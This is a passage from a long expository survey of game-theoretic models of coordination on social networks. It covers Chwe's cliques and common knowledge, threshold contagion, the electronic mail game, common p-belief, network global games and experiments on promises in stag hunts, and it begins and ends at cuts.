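Chwe's 2000 paper showed that "low dimensional" networks, such as a line or a circle, can be better for coordination than "high dimensional" ones with far more links. For a simple case, suppose everyone has threshold 3 and messages travel only one link. On a circle where each person has four neighbours, the nearest two on each side, any three people in a row form a clique, so everyone marches. On a ten-dimensional grid where each person is linked to the nearest person in both directions along every dimension, everyone has 20 neighbours, but no two neighbours of the same person talk to each other. Nobody marches because there are no cliques of three.

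The second example concerns "insurgents", people already inclined to take part. Chwe found that scattering them widely can help, but scattering them too widely can hurt. Suppose nine people form a circle and each talks only to her two neighbours. Three are insurgents with threshold 1. The other six have threshold 3, so each joins only if she is sure both her neighbours will march.

- If the three insurgents stand side by side, only they march.
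- If one other person stands between the first and second insurgents, and another between the second and third, those two people join and five march.
- If the insurgents are evenly spaced, with two people in each gap, everyone else has only one insurgent beside her, and again only three march.

Centola (2013) reviewed models of homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, and reported that moderate homophily can help participation spread, but too much can impede it by making people's circles less diverse.

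### Contagion on lines and grids

In a contagion model, people join after they see enough neighbours acting, so somebody has to go first. A person's payoff usually depends only on her neighbours' actions, whereas in Chwe's game it depends on the total number of marchers. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, worked out how far behaviour can spread this way in an infinite population. Each person chooses between an old and a new action, and takes the new one if at least a share q of her neighbours took it in the previous period. A network's contagion threshold is the largest q at which the new action can spread from some finite group to everyone. Unlike a person's threshold, it describes the whole network, and a high value means that behaviour spreads easily.

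On a line, each person has two neighbours. Suppose two adjacent people take the new action. If q is at most 1/2, one acting neighbour is enough, and the group grows by one person at each end in every period. If q is above 1/2, a person needs both neighbours to act first. The people just outside the group have only one acting neighbour each, so the group does not grow. The contagion threshold is therefore 1/2, and Morris proved that no network has a higher one.

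On a flat grid where each person has four neighbours, the contagion threshold is 1/4. Any finite group fits inside a rectangle, and anyone outside a rectangle has at most one neighbour in it. If people needed two of their four neighbours to act before they did, the new action could never spread beyond the rectangle. Adding the diagonal neighbours raises the contagion threshold to 3/8, because a person beside a long edge of the rectangle has three of her eight neighbours inside.

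Morris explained these results through cohesion. The cohesion of a group is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. If it is above 1 − q, every member has less than a share q of her neighbours outside, so the new action can't spread into the group. In one of Morris's examples, people live in regions arranged along a line. Each person is linked to everyone else in her own region and to one person in each adjacent region. With nine people per region, each person has ten neighbours. When an adjacent region adopts the new action, only one of those ten has adopted it, so the contagion threshold is 1/10.

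A tight group is an obstacle to contagion, although in Chwe's model the same group could start a march by itself. But overlapping circles of friends can help contagion. Morris found that the contagion threshold is close to 1/2 when the network is fairly uniform and the number of people within k links of a person grows less than exponentially with k. Growth is this slow when many of a person's neighbours' neighbours are already her own neighbours.

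### Wide bridges

A person can catch a cold or learn a football score from a single contact, but she may want to see several friends join a risky protest before she does. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) called a contagion complex if a person adopts it only after at least two neighbours have. They argued that long ties, which join people with few or no neighbours in common, often fail to spread such behaviour.

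On the circle with four neighbours each, suppose a person needs two active neighbours. One link across the circle gives somebody on the far side only one active neighbour, so nothing happens. Starting a new outbreak there takes three links. Two activate the first person, and the third, together with the link from that first person, activates the next. If each person needs a active neighbours, the bridge needs

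a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2

links. On a circle where everyone has z neighbours, adjacent neighbourhoods share a bridge of z(z + 2)/8 links. With four neighbours that is three, exactly the number needed, so moving one link to make a shortcut breaks the local chain. With ten neighbours it is fifteen, and some of the spare links can be moved safely.

Centola and Macy also simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each, replacing a growing share of local links with random ones. When one active neighbour was enough to activate a person, replacing fewer than a tenth of the links made spread almost as fast as on a fully random network. When two active neighbours were needed, a few random links didn't help, a moderate number did, and beyond a critical point the contagion almost never spread. As thresholds rose, the range in which random links helped narrowed and eventually disappeared.

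This seems to contradict Chwe's finding that weak ties are better when thresholds are high, but the two models differ in whose participation matters. In Chwe's simulations every participant counts, and a long tie brings news of many distant people at once. In Centola and Macy's, people respond only to their neighbours, so a thousand marchers across town make no difference to someone whose friends are at home. Chwe's model seems closer to a protest in which people want safety in numbers, and Centola and Macy's to one in which they want their friends' approval.

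### When extra ties reduce participation

In Siegel's model, from *Social Networks and Collective Action* (2009), a person with private motivation b joins when b > 1 − s, where s is the share of their neighbours taking part. People with b above 1, whom Siegel called rabble-rousers, join even if none of their neighbours do.

Suppose six people form a star, and one is a rabble-rouser while the rest have motivations between 0 and 1. If she is in the centre, the others see their only neighbour taking part, and everyone joins within two periods. If she is at a point of the star, the person in the centre sees one of his five neighbours taking part. He joins if his motivation is above 0.8, and the others then follow, but otherwise she protests alone.

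Siegel simulated groups of 1,000 people with an average motivation of 0.6, running each setting 1,000 times. When everyone was linked to everyone, average participation was 13 per cent when the standard deviation of motivation was 0.23 and 97 per cent when it was 0.3. The wider spread produces more rabble-rousers. With the wider spread, more links always increased participation, and mass protest broke out nearly every time with about 40 links per person in random networks, compared with about 70 on a circle.

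In the less varied group, adding links raised participation up to a point and then lowered it, because a new neighbour who stays home lowers s and weakens a rabble-rouser's influence. Peak participation was also more than twice as high in the circle, where people's friends overlap, as in the random network. In Chwe's model, an extra link can't lower participation when people require certainty, because people who stay home don't count against those who march.

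The same trade-off appeared in more realistic networks. Siegel found that a few ties between closed villages could triple participation, while more weak ties in a well-connected city could reduce it. Popular opinion leaders produced nearly full participation when all of them were keen and very little when all were reluctant. When their motivations were mixed, participation was lower than in networks without leaders. In a hierarchy with reluctant superiors, subordinates could still start a mass protest if they had enough ties among themselves.

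Centralised networks did better in simulations by Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988) because centralisation let organisers be selective about whom they recruited. This reason differs from the one in Siegel's model, where leaders influence all their followers without choosing among them.

### Starting together and following others

A six-person example in *Common Knowledge on Networks* shows how differently the two kinds of model can treat the same network. All six people are willing to join a party of three. Ann talks to Ben, Cara and Dan, who don't talk to each other. Ben also talks to Eve and Finn, who talk to each other. Cara and Dan took part in the previous period.

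Under contagion, Ann joins because she has seen two neighbours take part, while Finn has seen nobody take part and stays home. Under common knowledge, Ben, Eve and Finn can join without waiting for a first mover because they form a clique. Ann stays home because she can't be sure that any of her neighbours has enough companions.

Cara and Dan needed some outside reason to go first, but contagion can draw in more people than a simultaneous decision even without one. Suppose five people are linked in a line, with thresholds of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, counting themselves. The two at the ends act first, their neighbours follow, and the person in the middle then sees two others acting and joins. If messages travel only one link and everyone decides at once, the middle person does not act, because she knows that her neighbours have threshold 2 but not that the people beyond them are willing. With one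 more period of messages, she would learn this and join.

*Common Knowledge on Networks* also compares the two rules in simulated networks of 100 people with an average of eighteen links each. After taking part, people became less eager in one scenario, a repeated hunt, and more eager in the other, a fad. The table shows the change in how often a person took part, in standard deviations, when a measure of her position in the network rose by one standard deviation. Clustering is the share of pairs of her neighbours who are linked to each other, and betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other people that pass through her.

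| | Clustering, hunt | Clustering, fad | Betweenness, hunt | Betweenness, fad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Contagion | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Participation was also less equal under common knowledge. In the hunts, its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone takes part equally often, was 0.159, compared with 0.055 under contagion. The paper suggests that researchers could use clustering to detect common knowledge in real groups. This is reasonable, but clustering was almost bound to matter in the simulations because the common knowledge rule required cliques. In real groups, people in a cluster also share interests and hear the same news, and either could produce the same pattern.

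Joint action and contagion can also be two outcomes of one game. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) models people who know the whole network and everyone's preferences, and who care only about their neighbours' actions. If nobody is acting at first and each person responds to what she sees, the group reaches the smallest equilibrium, in which the fewest people act. If any group can agree to switch together, and more participation always benefits those involved, only the largest equilibrium survives, provided that groups make only agreements that none of their own members would want to break.

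When everyone needs k acting neighbours, the largest equilibrium is the network's k-core, the largest set of people who each have at least k links to others in the set. It can be found, as in Chwe's game, by repeatedly removing anyone who would have too few acting neighbours. Suppose each person in the square and the kite needs two. In the kite's largest equilibrium, Dan stays home and the three people in the triangle act. In the square's, all four people act, although none of them would march in Chwe's model. They stay home there because they don't know enough about who is willing, whereas Langtry and colleagues assume that everyone already knows this. In a contagion model without a first mover, everyone stays home in both networks.

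The largest equilibrium can still be fragile. In one example, halving the strength of one link changed nothing, but reducing it by a further 2 per cent made three people stop acting.

### When long ties speed up spread

Centola and Macy's main results assume that a person never joins before enough neighbours have. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, showed that rare exceptions to this rule can reverse the disadvantage of long ties. They started with a circle of people who each had four neighbours and normally needed two active neighbours before joining. They kept everyone's links to the nearest person on each side and replaced the other links with random ones.

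The time to reach everyone grows in proportion to n on the original circle and roughly as √n/q on the rewired one, where q is the chance per period that a person joins with only one active neighbour. The rare people who join this way carry the behaviour past gaps in the circle. Once a long enough stretch is active, two of its random links will sometimes reach the same distant person and start a new outbreak there. In simulations with 1,000 people, rewiring sped up the spread when q was above 0.0074. Replacing only a few links slowed it, because this opened gaps without creating enough long ties to compensate. Eckles and colleagues also found that random rewiring sped up spread in simulations on hundreds of real social networks.

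Participation may also be uncertain after a person's threshold is met. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, gave people a lower chance of joining below the threshold than above it. Random ties then expose more people, while clustered ties make it more likely that a person is exposed to several sources. For example, suppose everyone has six neighbours, the higher chance applies from the third active neighbour, and the process starts with one person and two of her neighbours. In a random network these three expose 14 others at first, each to only one source. In a clustered network they expose six, some of them to several sources.

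Wan and colleagues found that, even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by 5 per cent in only 22 per cent of the combinations of joining probabilities they examined. Clustering helped mainly when people almost never joined below the threshold and almost always joined above it. Its advantage shrank further when people influenced their neighbours for longer. A behaviour therefore does not necessarily spread better in clustered networks just because people are more likely to adopt it once enough of their neighbours have.

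Much then depends on what thresholds people have. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured them in 399 people, who chose between a sure 100 points and a "product" that paid either 300 points or nothing. Participants said whether they would adopt the product if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. When they knew the odds, adopters needed an average of 0.30 peers to have adopted an attractive product and 1.83 for a less attractive one. Hiding half the information about the attractive product raised its average to 1.59. Some people never needed more than one peer, whatever the product.

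Lazzaro and colleagues simulated these thresholds on circular networks in which each person had four neighbours. Long ties never reduced the final number of adopters, and they helped most when thresholds were intermediate. When thresholds were high, hardly anyone beyond the starting pair adopted on any network, and when they were very low, the product spread almost everywhere with or without long ties.

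This is good evidence against assuming that everyone has the same fixed threshold, but weaker evidence about protests, because someone deciding whether to march needs others to march too. The participants used their peers' choices as clues to a product's quality, and their own payoff didn't depend on how many others adopted it.

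## Coordination when people are confident but not certain

Chwe's marchers need certainty, which real people rarely have. Messages get lost, listeners get distracted, and even two people who look each other in the eye don't notice it at exactly the same instant. If joint action required exact common knowledge, it would be very rare. People presumably manage with something close to common knowledge, but it isn't obvious what counts as close.

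### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows that even a very long finite chain of "I know that you know" can fail to produce coordination. The argument is easiest to follow with the payoffs of the threshold game.

Ann and Ben are thinking of marching to a square. Police guard it with probability 0.51 and leave it unguarded with probability 0.49. These figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Marching has a utility of 1 if both go and the square is unguarded, and −z otherwise. Only Ann can see the square. If it is unguarded, her computer automatically e-mails Ben's, his automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each person's screen shows how many messages their own computer has sent.

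Let ε be 0.01 and z be 1, so that each person needs a probability of at least 0.5 to march.

- If Ann's screen shows 0, the police are there and she stays home.
- If Ben's screen shows 0, either the police are there (probability 0.51) or Ann's message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). He puts the chance of meeting police at about 0.99 and stays home.
- If Ann's screen shows 1, either her message got lost (0.01) or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). She puts the chance that her own message got lost at 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.503. Ben's screen would then show 0 and he would stay home. The chance that he marches is at most 0.497, so she stays home.
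- If Ben's screen shows 1, either his reply got lost, in which case Ann's screen shows 1 and she stays home, or her next message did. He also puts the chance that she marches at 0.497 at most, and stays home.

The same calculation works for 2, 3 and every higher number. When ε is 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average before the exchange stops. Ann and Ben would typically know that the square is unguarded, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they would still stay home.

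More reliable computers make the exchange last longer but don't solve the problem, because whoever is waiting for a confirmation still thinks it slightly more likely than not that her last message was lost. A smaller penalty would help. If z were 0.5, each person would need only a one-third probability that the other would march, and they could both march whenever their screens showed at least 1.

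Ann and Ben would do better without the confirmations, because Ann notices when one is missing. If Ben's computer couldn't reply, Ann would be 99% sure that her only message had arrived. She could then march whenever the square was unguarded, and Ben could march whenever he heard from her, even if z were as high as 99.

*Faulty Communication* extends the result of the e-mail game to messages with more realistic timing, and to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all at once. Few people would follow the reasoning through dozens of steps, but the game is a good reason not to treat many levels of knowledge as nearly the same as common knowledge.

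### Learning at different times

Even messages that always arrive can fail to produce common knowledge. Suppose Ann's message takes either one or two seconds, and Ben can't tell when she sent it. Two seconds after sending it, Ann knows that Ben has it. But it may have only just reached him, and for all he knows it took one second, in which case Ann can't yet be sure that it has arrived. She has to wait another second before she knows that he knows that she knows, and each further level requires more waiting. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses traced the difficulty to the definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to acquire it at the same instant. Taken literally, the definition implies that nothing people say in a video meeting becomes common knowledge, because connection delays vary.

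In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) define common knowledge by events in each person's own experience rather than by clock time. For example, when Ann sends a message, she knows that when Ben receives it, he will know that she knew what it said when she sent it, and so on without end. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending a message creates this kind of common knowledge if and only if, in every possible course of events, sending and receiving either both happen, perhaps hours apart, or neither does.

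In their example, two generals want to attack a city together at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are favourable and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the old sense doesn't arise before sundown, yet the first general can safely start preparing when the messenger leaves, and the second when the messenger arrives.

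The new definition doesn't help Ann and Ben in the electronic mail game, because messages in that game can get lost. People can therefore act together without knowing when a message will arrive, as long as it is certain to arrive in time, but doubt about whether it will arrive at all can prevent them from doing so. Leaflets delivered to every house at some point in the week before a march could work as well as a broadcast that everyone hears at once, if people could count on the deliveries.

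### Common p-belief

People usually can't be certain that others will act with them. In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined a weaker form of common knowledge that allows for this doubt, replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at each of its infinitely many levels. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on.

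Monderer and Samet gave an equivalent definition that doesn't require checking the levels one by one. A fact is common p-belief if some event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone gives both the event and the fact a probability of at least p.

Suppose a radio station announces that the square is unguarded, and Ann and Ben each hear it with probability 0.95, independently of each other. Let E be the event that both hear it. Whenever E happens, each has heard the announcement and gives a probability of 0.95 to the other having heard it, so each gives E a probability of 0.95. Ann also gives a probability of at least 0.95 to Ben believing E this strongly, because he does so whenever E happens. The same reasoning applies to Ben and to every higher level of belief. If both plan to march on hearing the announcement, each who hears it has a 0.95 chance that the other will march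 too, which is enough for any z up to 19.

When p is 0.5 or more, no event of this kind in the electronic mail game would get Ann and Ben to the square. The event that both screens show at least 5 fails, for example, because when Ann's screen shows exactly 5, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Ben's shows 4. Any similar event has a borderline case like this, in which one person can't be confident that the other's number also falls within the event's range. The radio audience has no such case, because everyone who hears the announcement is equally confident that the others heard it.

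*Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* describes Monderer and Samet's main finding as an approximation result. When p is close to 1, people with common p-belief behave almost as they would with common knowledge, which isn't true of people with many levels of ordinary knowledge. For example, Aumann proved that two people with the same prior beliefs can't have common knowledge that their current estimates of an event's probability differ. If the estimates are only common p-belief, they can differ, but only slightly. Gonczarowski and Moses note that their own definition can be weakened in the same way when penalties are finite.

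The confidence a group needs depends on its thresholds as well as on z. Suppose ten people each hear the announcement with probability 0.95. If all ten must march, someone who has heard it puts the chance that the other nine did too at 0.95⁹, or 0.63, which is enough only if z is at most 1.7. If each needs only five companions, the chance that at least five others heard it is above 0.999, and they can march even if the penalties are very severe.

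### Friends as a sample of the public

The people of a city rarely all hear something together, so even common p-belief may be too strong a requirement. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* defines a weaker condition that need hold only among a share μ of the population. At least that share must believe a fact with probability at least p, at least that share must believe with probability at least p that the first requirement is met, and so on. The paper applies this condition to a revolt in which people see whether their neighbours are willing to take part, as in Chwe's model.

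In the paper's main example, many people live on a grid with no boundary, each with four neighbours. The public mood is equally likely to be against the government or for it. Each person is willing to revolt with probability 0.8 if the mood is against the government, and with probability 0.2 if the mood is for it. A willing person joins if she believes with probability at least 0.4 that half the population will join.

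Each person has five clues to the public mood: her own attitude and those of her four neighbours. If three of the five are willing, the odds that the mood is against the government are 4 to 1. If only two are willing, the odds are 1 to 4. A willing person therefore joins if at least two of her neighbours are also willing. When the mood is against the government, 78 per cent of people meet this condition, so in a large population turnout will almost certainly reach the half that everyone needs. The people who join can work this out, and their confidence is justified.

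The largest cliques in this grid are pairs, so people who insisted on certainty could never start a revolt of any size on it. When people need only be confident, about four fifths of the population can, because each person treats her friends as a sample of the public. Chwe's networks have to work even under pessimistic beliefs, where a person learns nothing about strangers from her friends' willingness.

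The table works out the same example for people with fewer neighbours.

| Neighbours per person | Willing neighbours needed to join | Share who join, mood against government | Share who join, mood for government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 77% | 7% |
| 3 | 1 | 79% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 78% | 4% |

Having more neighbours hardly changes the size of a successful revolt, but it keeps people from joining a hopeless one. A willing person with only one neighbour gives too much weight to her own attitude because she has little other information. If her neighbour is unwilling, she still thinks the odds are even.

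The paper found that in a large population the result depends only on how many neighbours each person has, not on who those neighbours are or whether they know each other. This is the opposite of Chwe's result for the square and the kite. When p is 1, however, the model again reduces to a search for cliques.

The result depends on people's attitudes being independent given the public mood. But friends tend to have similar attitudes, so a dissident whose friends are all dissidents has learned much less about the city than the calculation implies. She should give her friends' attitudes less weight if she knows this. Otherwise, she may join a protest expecting a much larger crowd than turns up.

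### Neighbours with nearly the same information

In the revolt model, people need a share of the whole population to join them. Rospuskova and colleagues study the case where people need their own neighbours to join them, and here the shape of the network matters a great deal. Their model is a global game, a coordination game where each person has her own imperfect information about whether the action is worthwhile.

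The state is equally likely to be high or low. A person can play safe and get 0, or take a risky action. The risk gives her α if the state is high and all her neighbours take it too, and −β otherwise. She takes it if she puts the probability of success at q or more, where

q = β/(α + β).

With α = 1 and β = z, this cut-off is z/(1 + z), the same as in the threshold game. But here she needs all her neighbours and nobody else, so the same links serve as both the communication network and the interaction network.

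Before choosing, each person receives a private signal that is correct with probability s, which is above one half. She also sees the signals of everyone within distance r of her. As r grows, everyone becomes almost certain of the state. For example, if s is 0.8 and a person sees 15 favourable signals and 6 unfavourable ones, the odds that the state is high are about 260,000 to 1.

A person also needs to be confident that her neighbours will take the risk, and they need to be confident about their own neighbours. Rospuskova and colleagues call this condition network q-belief. A person has network q-belief if she assigns probability at least q to the state being high, probability at least q to the state being high and all her neighbours believing so with probability at least q, and so on without end. Each level involves only a person's own neighbours, whereas common q-belief would require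 her to consider the whole population at every level. In the largest equilibrium, people take the risk exactly when they have network q-belief.

### Why the line fails

On a line with r = 10, each person sees her own signal and those of the ten people on each side, 21 in all. Her neighbour on either side sees 20 of the same signals, so each of the two sees one signal that the other doesn't. Rospuskova and colleagues use the term "information boundary" for the signals that a person sees but her neighbour doesn't.

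Suppose s is 0.8 and z is 9, so q is 0.9. Ann stands at position 0 and sees the signals of the 21 people from −10 to 10, all favourable. She can't rule out that everyone from 11 to 31 has an unfavourable signal. The table shows what people between her and that region would see in that case.

| Position | Favourable signals | Unfavourable signals | Probability that the state is high | Why she plays safe |
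|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 0.8 | Her evidence is too weak |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | 0.985 | Person 10 may play safe |
| 8 | 13 | 8 | 0.999 | Person 9 may play safe |
| 0 (Ann) | 21 | 0 | Almost 1 | Person 1 may play safe |

Person 9 has good evidence that the state is high, but she can't see person 20's signal, and person 10 can. Even in the high state, that signal is unfavourable with probability 0.2. If it is, person 10 sees only 11 favourable signals against 10 unfavourable ones and plays safe. So person 9 puts the chance that person 10 takes the risk at no more than 0.8. She needs that chance to be at least 0.9 to take the risk herself, so she plays safe.

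Person 8 can't see person 19's signal. If that signal is unfavourable, person 9 is in the position just described, so person 8 plays safe too. The same reasoning applies to each person back along the line to Ann, who plays safe although every signal she has seen is favourable. The argument works from any starting point, so everyone plays safe whatever they see.

A larger r doesn't help. It makes everyone surer of the state and puts the people with weak evidence further away, but each neighbour still sees one signal that is unfavourable with probability 0.2. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that playing safe is the only equilibrium on a line whenever q is above s. They compare the argument to the electronic mail game, with distance along the line in place of the number of messages.

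### Why the grid succeeds

On a grid where each person has four neighbours, the people within distance r of someone form a diamond containing 2r² + 2r + 1 people, including that person. If everyone sees the signals within distance r = 10, each person sees 221 signals. Any given neighbour doesn't see 2r + 1 = 21 of these, and sees 21 others that the person doesn't.

A person has less doubt about what her neighbour will do when the neighbour sees 21 signals that she can't see than when he sees only one. She needs to predict only whether those signals, taken together, will be favourable enough for him to take the risk, and the average of many signals is easier to predict than a single one. In the high state, a single signal is unfavourable with probability 0.2, while the chance that most of 21 signals are unfavourable is about one in a thousand. As r grows, so does the number of unseen signals,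 and the chance that most of them are unfavourable shrinks towards zero, whereas on the line the chance of an unfavourable signal stays at 0.2.

People still need a rule under which anyone who only just meets the condition for acting can be confident that others will act too. Suppose each person takes the risk if at least 70 per cent of the signals she sees are favourable. A person who sees exactly 70 per cent may notice that the favourable signals are concentrated on the side that her neighbour can't see. Her neighbour then probably sees less than 70 per cent, so she can't be confident that he will take the risk.

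Rospuskova and colleagues avoid this with a stricter rule. A person takes the risk only if favourable signals are plentiful in every sizeable part of her diamond that could be the overlap between several people's views. She has therefore checked the part she shares with her neighbour, and the fringe of his diamond that she cannot see will almost certainly be favourable enough. If she passes the rule, she can be confident that her neighbours pass it too. Each person has at most (2r + 1)⁴ such regions to check. As r grows, the chance of failure in any one region shrinks much faster than the number of regions grows, so nearly everyone passes in the high state.

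For any q below 1, there is then some r beyond which people on the grid can coordinate with high probability in the high state. The theorem doesn't establish how large r has to be, and r = 10 may not be enough when penalties are severe. The result also holds for higher-dimensional grids and other networks with similar geometry.

Success can be very fragile at a given r. Suppose r is 10 and we attach to the grid a single chain of 21 people, each of whom talks only to the people immediately before and after her. Moving outwards, each person sees at most one signal that the previous person didn't. When q is above s, the line argument therefore rules out the risky action along the chain. Nobody takes the risk unless all her neighbours do, so nobody on the grid takes it either. It would be surprising if a few people on the edge of a city could stop everyone else in it from acting, so the assumption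 that every neighbour must act is probably too strict for most protests, though it may suit a task that fails if any partner drops out.

### Matching neighbours

The line does better than the grid when people only have to make the same choice as their neighbours. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* studies choices such as which side of the road to drive on, where neither option is better in itself and people have no prior reason to favour either. A person loses 2 for each neighbour who chooses differently. People can send each other private messages up to distance r.

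A simple solution is to divide the network into communities and give each one a leader. The leader tosses a coin and tells everyone in the community what to choose. Neighbours in the same community always match, and neighbours in different communities match half the time. A person at a border has no reason to disobey, because she doesn't know what the other community's leader has said.

With r = 10, communities on a line can contain 21 people, so one link in 21 crosses a border and one in 42 is a mismatch. On a grid, the paper uses squares of 11 by 11 people, so one link in 11 crosses a border and one in 22 is a mismatch. The paper proves that no other method can do better than using these leaders on a long circle, which looks like a line to everyone on it.

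Coordination of this kind fails on networks that branch like a tree. On an infinite binary tree, any community has at least as many links to outsiders as it has members, so a large share of its members are on its border, however far messages travel. Many random networks look like trees locally and have the same problem. The paper proves that no use of messages can solve it, even if people follow instructions against their own interest.

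Public messages make matching a little harder. If leaders put up signs that people in other communities can read, a person with more neighbours across the border than on her own side will follow the wrong leader. The communities then have to leave such people out, which reduces efficiency somewhat.

### Why the models disagree about dimension

The table compares the line and the grid in the two 2026 papers, with r = 10 except where it says otherwise.

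| | Line | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a person sees | 21 | 221 |
| Signals unseen by a given neighbour | 1 | 21 |
| Risky action, q above s | Nobody takes it, however large r is | Nearly everyone can take it in the high state if r is large enough |
| Matching, share of links that mismatch | 1 in 42 | 1 in 22 |

Chwe also found that low-dimensional networks can be better for coordination, which agrees with the matching game but seems to contradict Rospuskova and colleagues. The results differ because the models differ in what people are uncertain about, how confident they need to be, and whose participation they need.

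Low-dimensional networks help Chwe's marchers because they often contain cliques, and a marcher can't infer anything about the willingness of people she doesn't hear from. In the global game, every signal is evidence about the same state, so a person who knows the state can predict signals she hasn't seen. High-dimensional networks help there because they give her more signals to average.

Averaging signals can't make people certain, because all of the signals could be wrong. If people needed certainty to act (q = 1), nobody would take the risk on the grid either, so the grid has an advantage only when q is below 1.

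Chwe's marchers can also count anyone towards their thresholds, so doubts elsewhere don't affect a large enough clique. In the global game, nobody can ignore a doubtful neighbour, so a doubt anywhere on the line can spread to everyone.

In the matching game, people only have to break a tie in the same way as their neighbours, and there is no fact they need to learn. They fail at the borders between communities. The line is best because its communities have the fewest border links.

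Whether a low-dimensional network helps coordination therefore depends on what people are unsure about. Chwe's reasoning seems more accurate for a dangerous protest in which people fear that their acquaintances will back out. If people mainly wonder whether the regime is weak or widely hated, evidence from many separate sources is more useful, and hearing the same news as their friends adds little.

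### Global games on networks

Most of these models still have more than one equilibrium. Even on the grid, everyone playing safe remains an equilibrium. In other global games, people get very precise but slightly different information about how attractive the action is, which leaves only one equilibrium.

Leister, Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion*, studied a case in which people don't communicate and links show only whose actions affect whom. Suppose a person who acts gets x, which may be negative, plus 1 for each neighbour who acts. If two neighbours both know x exactly and it lies between −1 and 0, both acting and neither acting are equilibria. Now suppose each sees x with a tiny private error and acts if her estimate is above some cut-off. A person whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks her neighbour is equally likely to be above or below it,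 so she expects x + 0.5 from acting. The only possible equilibrium cut-off is therefore −0.5, where she is indifferent. At x = −0.75, each would gain 0.25 if both acted, but neither does. Chwe's assumption that people reach the equilibrium with the most participation would be too optimistic here.

In a larger group, the cut-off depends on the number of links per person. A clique of four has six links, or 1.5 per person, so its members act when x is above −1.5. If a fifth person has a link to just one of them, she acts only when x is above −1, when she can be sure her neighbour is acting. Leister and colleagues found that networks divide into sets of people who share a cut-off. A change that makes acting less attractive to one person affects everyone in her set but nobody outside it, so discouraging the fifth person would leave the clique's cut-off unchanged.

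Chwe's square and kite each have as many links as people, and everyone in either network acts when x is above −1. The difference between the networks disappears when people already have nearly the same information and no longer learn through their links who is willing to act.

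## What a link reveals to the people it connects

In Chwe's model, a link lets one person learn whether another is willing to act. What they learn is always true, and everyone knows who talks to whom. Real acquaintances may lie to each other. They also see what others do, not just hear what they say, and they often don't know who their friends' friends are. Each of these differences changes which networks let people act together.

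### Promises to act

Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to act may be worthless even between people who would both gain by keeping it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain the argument with a coordination game called a stag hunt. Artemis and Calliope each choose whether to hunt stag, which requires both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. The table gives Artemis's payoffs, and Calliope's are the same with the names exchanged.

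| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9 | 0 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8 | 7 |

Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep the promise, because she gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits. Farrell and Rabin call a message like this self-committing. But suppose Artemis plans to hunt rabbits. She would still like Calliope to hunt stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7. She therefore makes the same promise whatever she plans to do, and Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin would say the promise is not self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to believe it even when it is false.

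Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. Charness (1998) tested whether it would in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, with these payoffs multiplied by ten and with two versions in which a player who hunted stag alone did less badly. Without messages, players hunted stag 35 per cent of the time. When one player sent a written message before both chose, 94 per cent of those who received a promise to hunt stag hunted stag themselves, and senders kept the promise just as often.

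When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew this, players hunted stag only 52 per cent of the time after such a promise, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. A sender who has not yet decided can persuade herself as well as her partner to hunt stag, but once she has decided, her message can only be an attempt to influence him. The players also weren't simply keeping their word, since in a prisoner's dilemma senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of all choices were to defect.

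Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. In their version both players sent messages at once, and the safe choice paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. According to Charness's summary, after both players had announced the risky action, they chose it only half the time. In a similar game where the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, they chose it 96 per cent of the time. People seem to trust a promise less when the speaker would profit from breaking it.

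Chwe's payoffs resemble the second game, because staying home always yields 0. De Jaegher still applies Aumann's objection to the threshold game, since a person who plans to stay home loses nothing by promising to come. The objection is much stronger for a protest whose success would also benefit those who stayed home. *An experimental study on the effects of communication, credibility, and clustering* (2019) reports that in a harder game on eight-person networks, messages that gave only an intended action had almost no effect, although free chat worked very well.

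### Saying who is willing

De Jaegher avoids the objection by supposing that some people may be unavailable for action. Speakers then use messages to state a fact about themselves instead of a plan. Whether others can believe them depends on what an unwilling person gains by lying.

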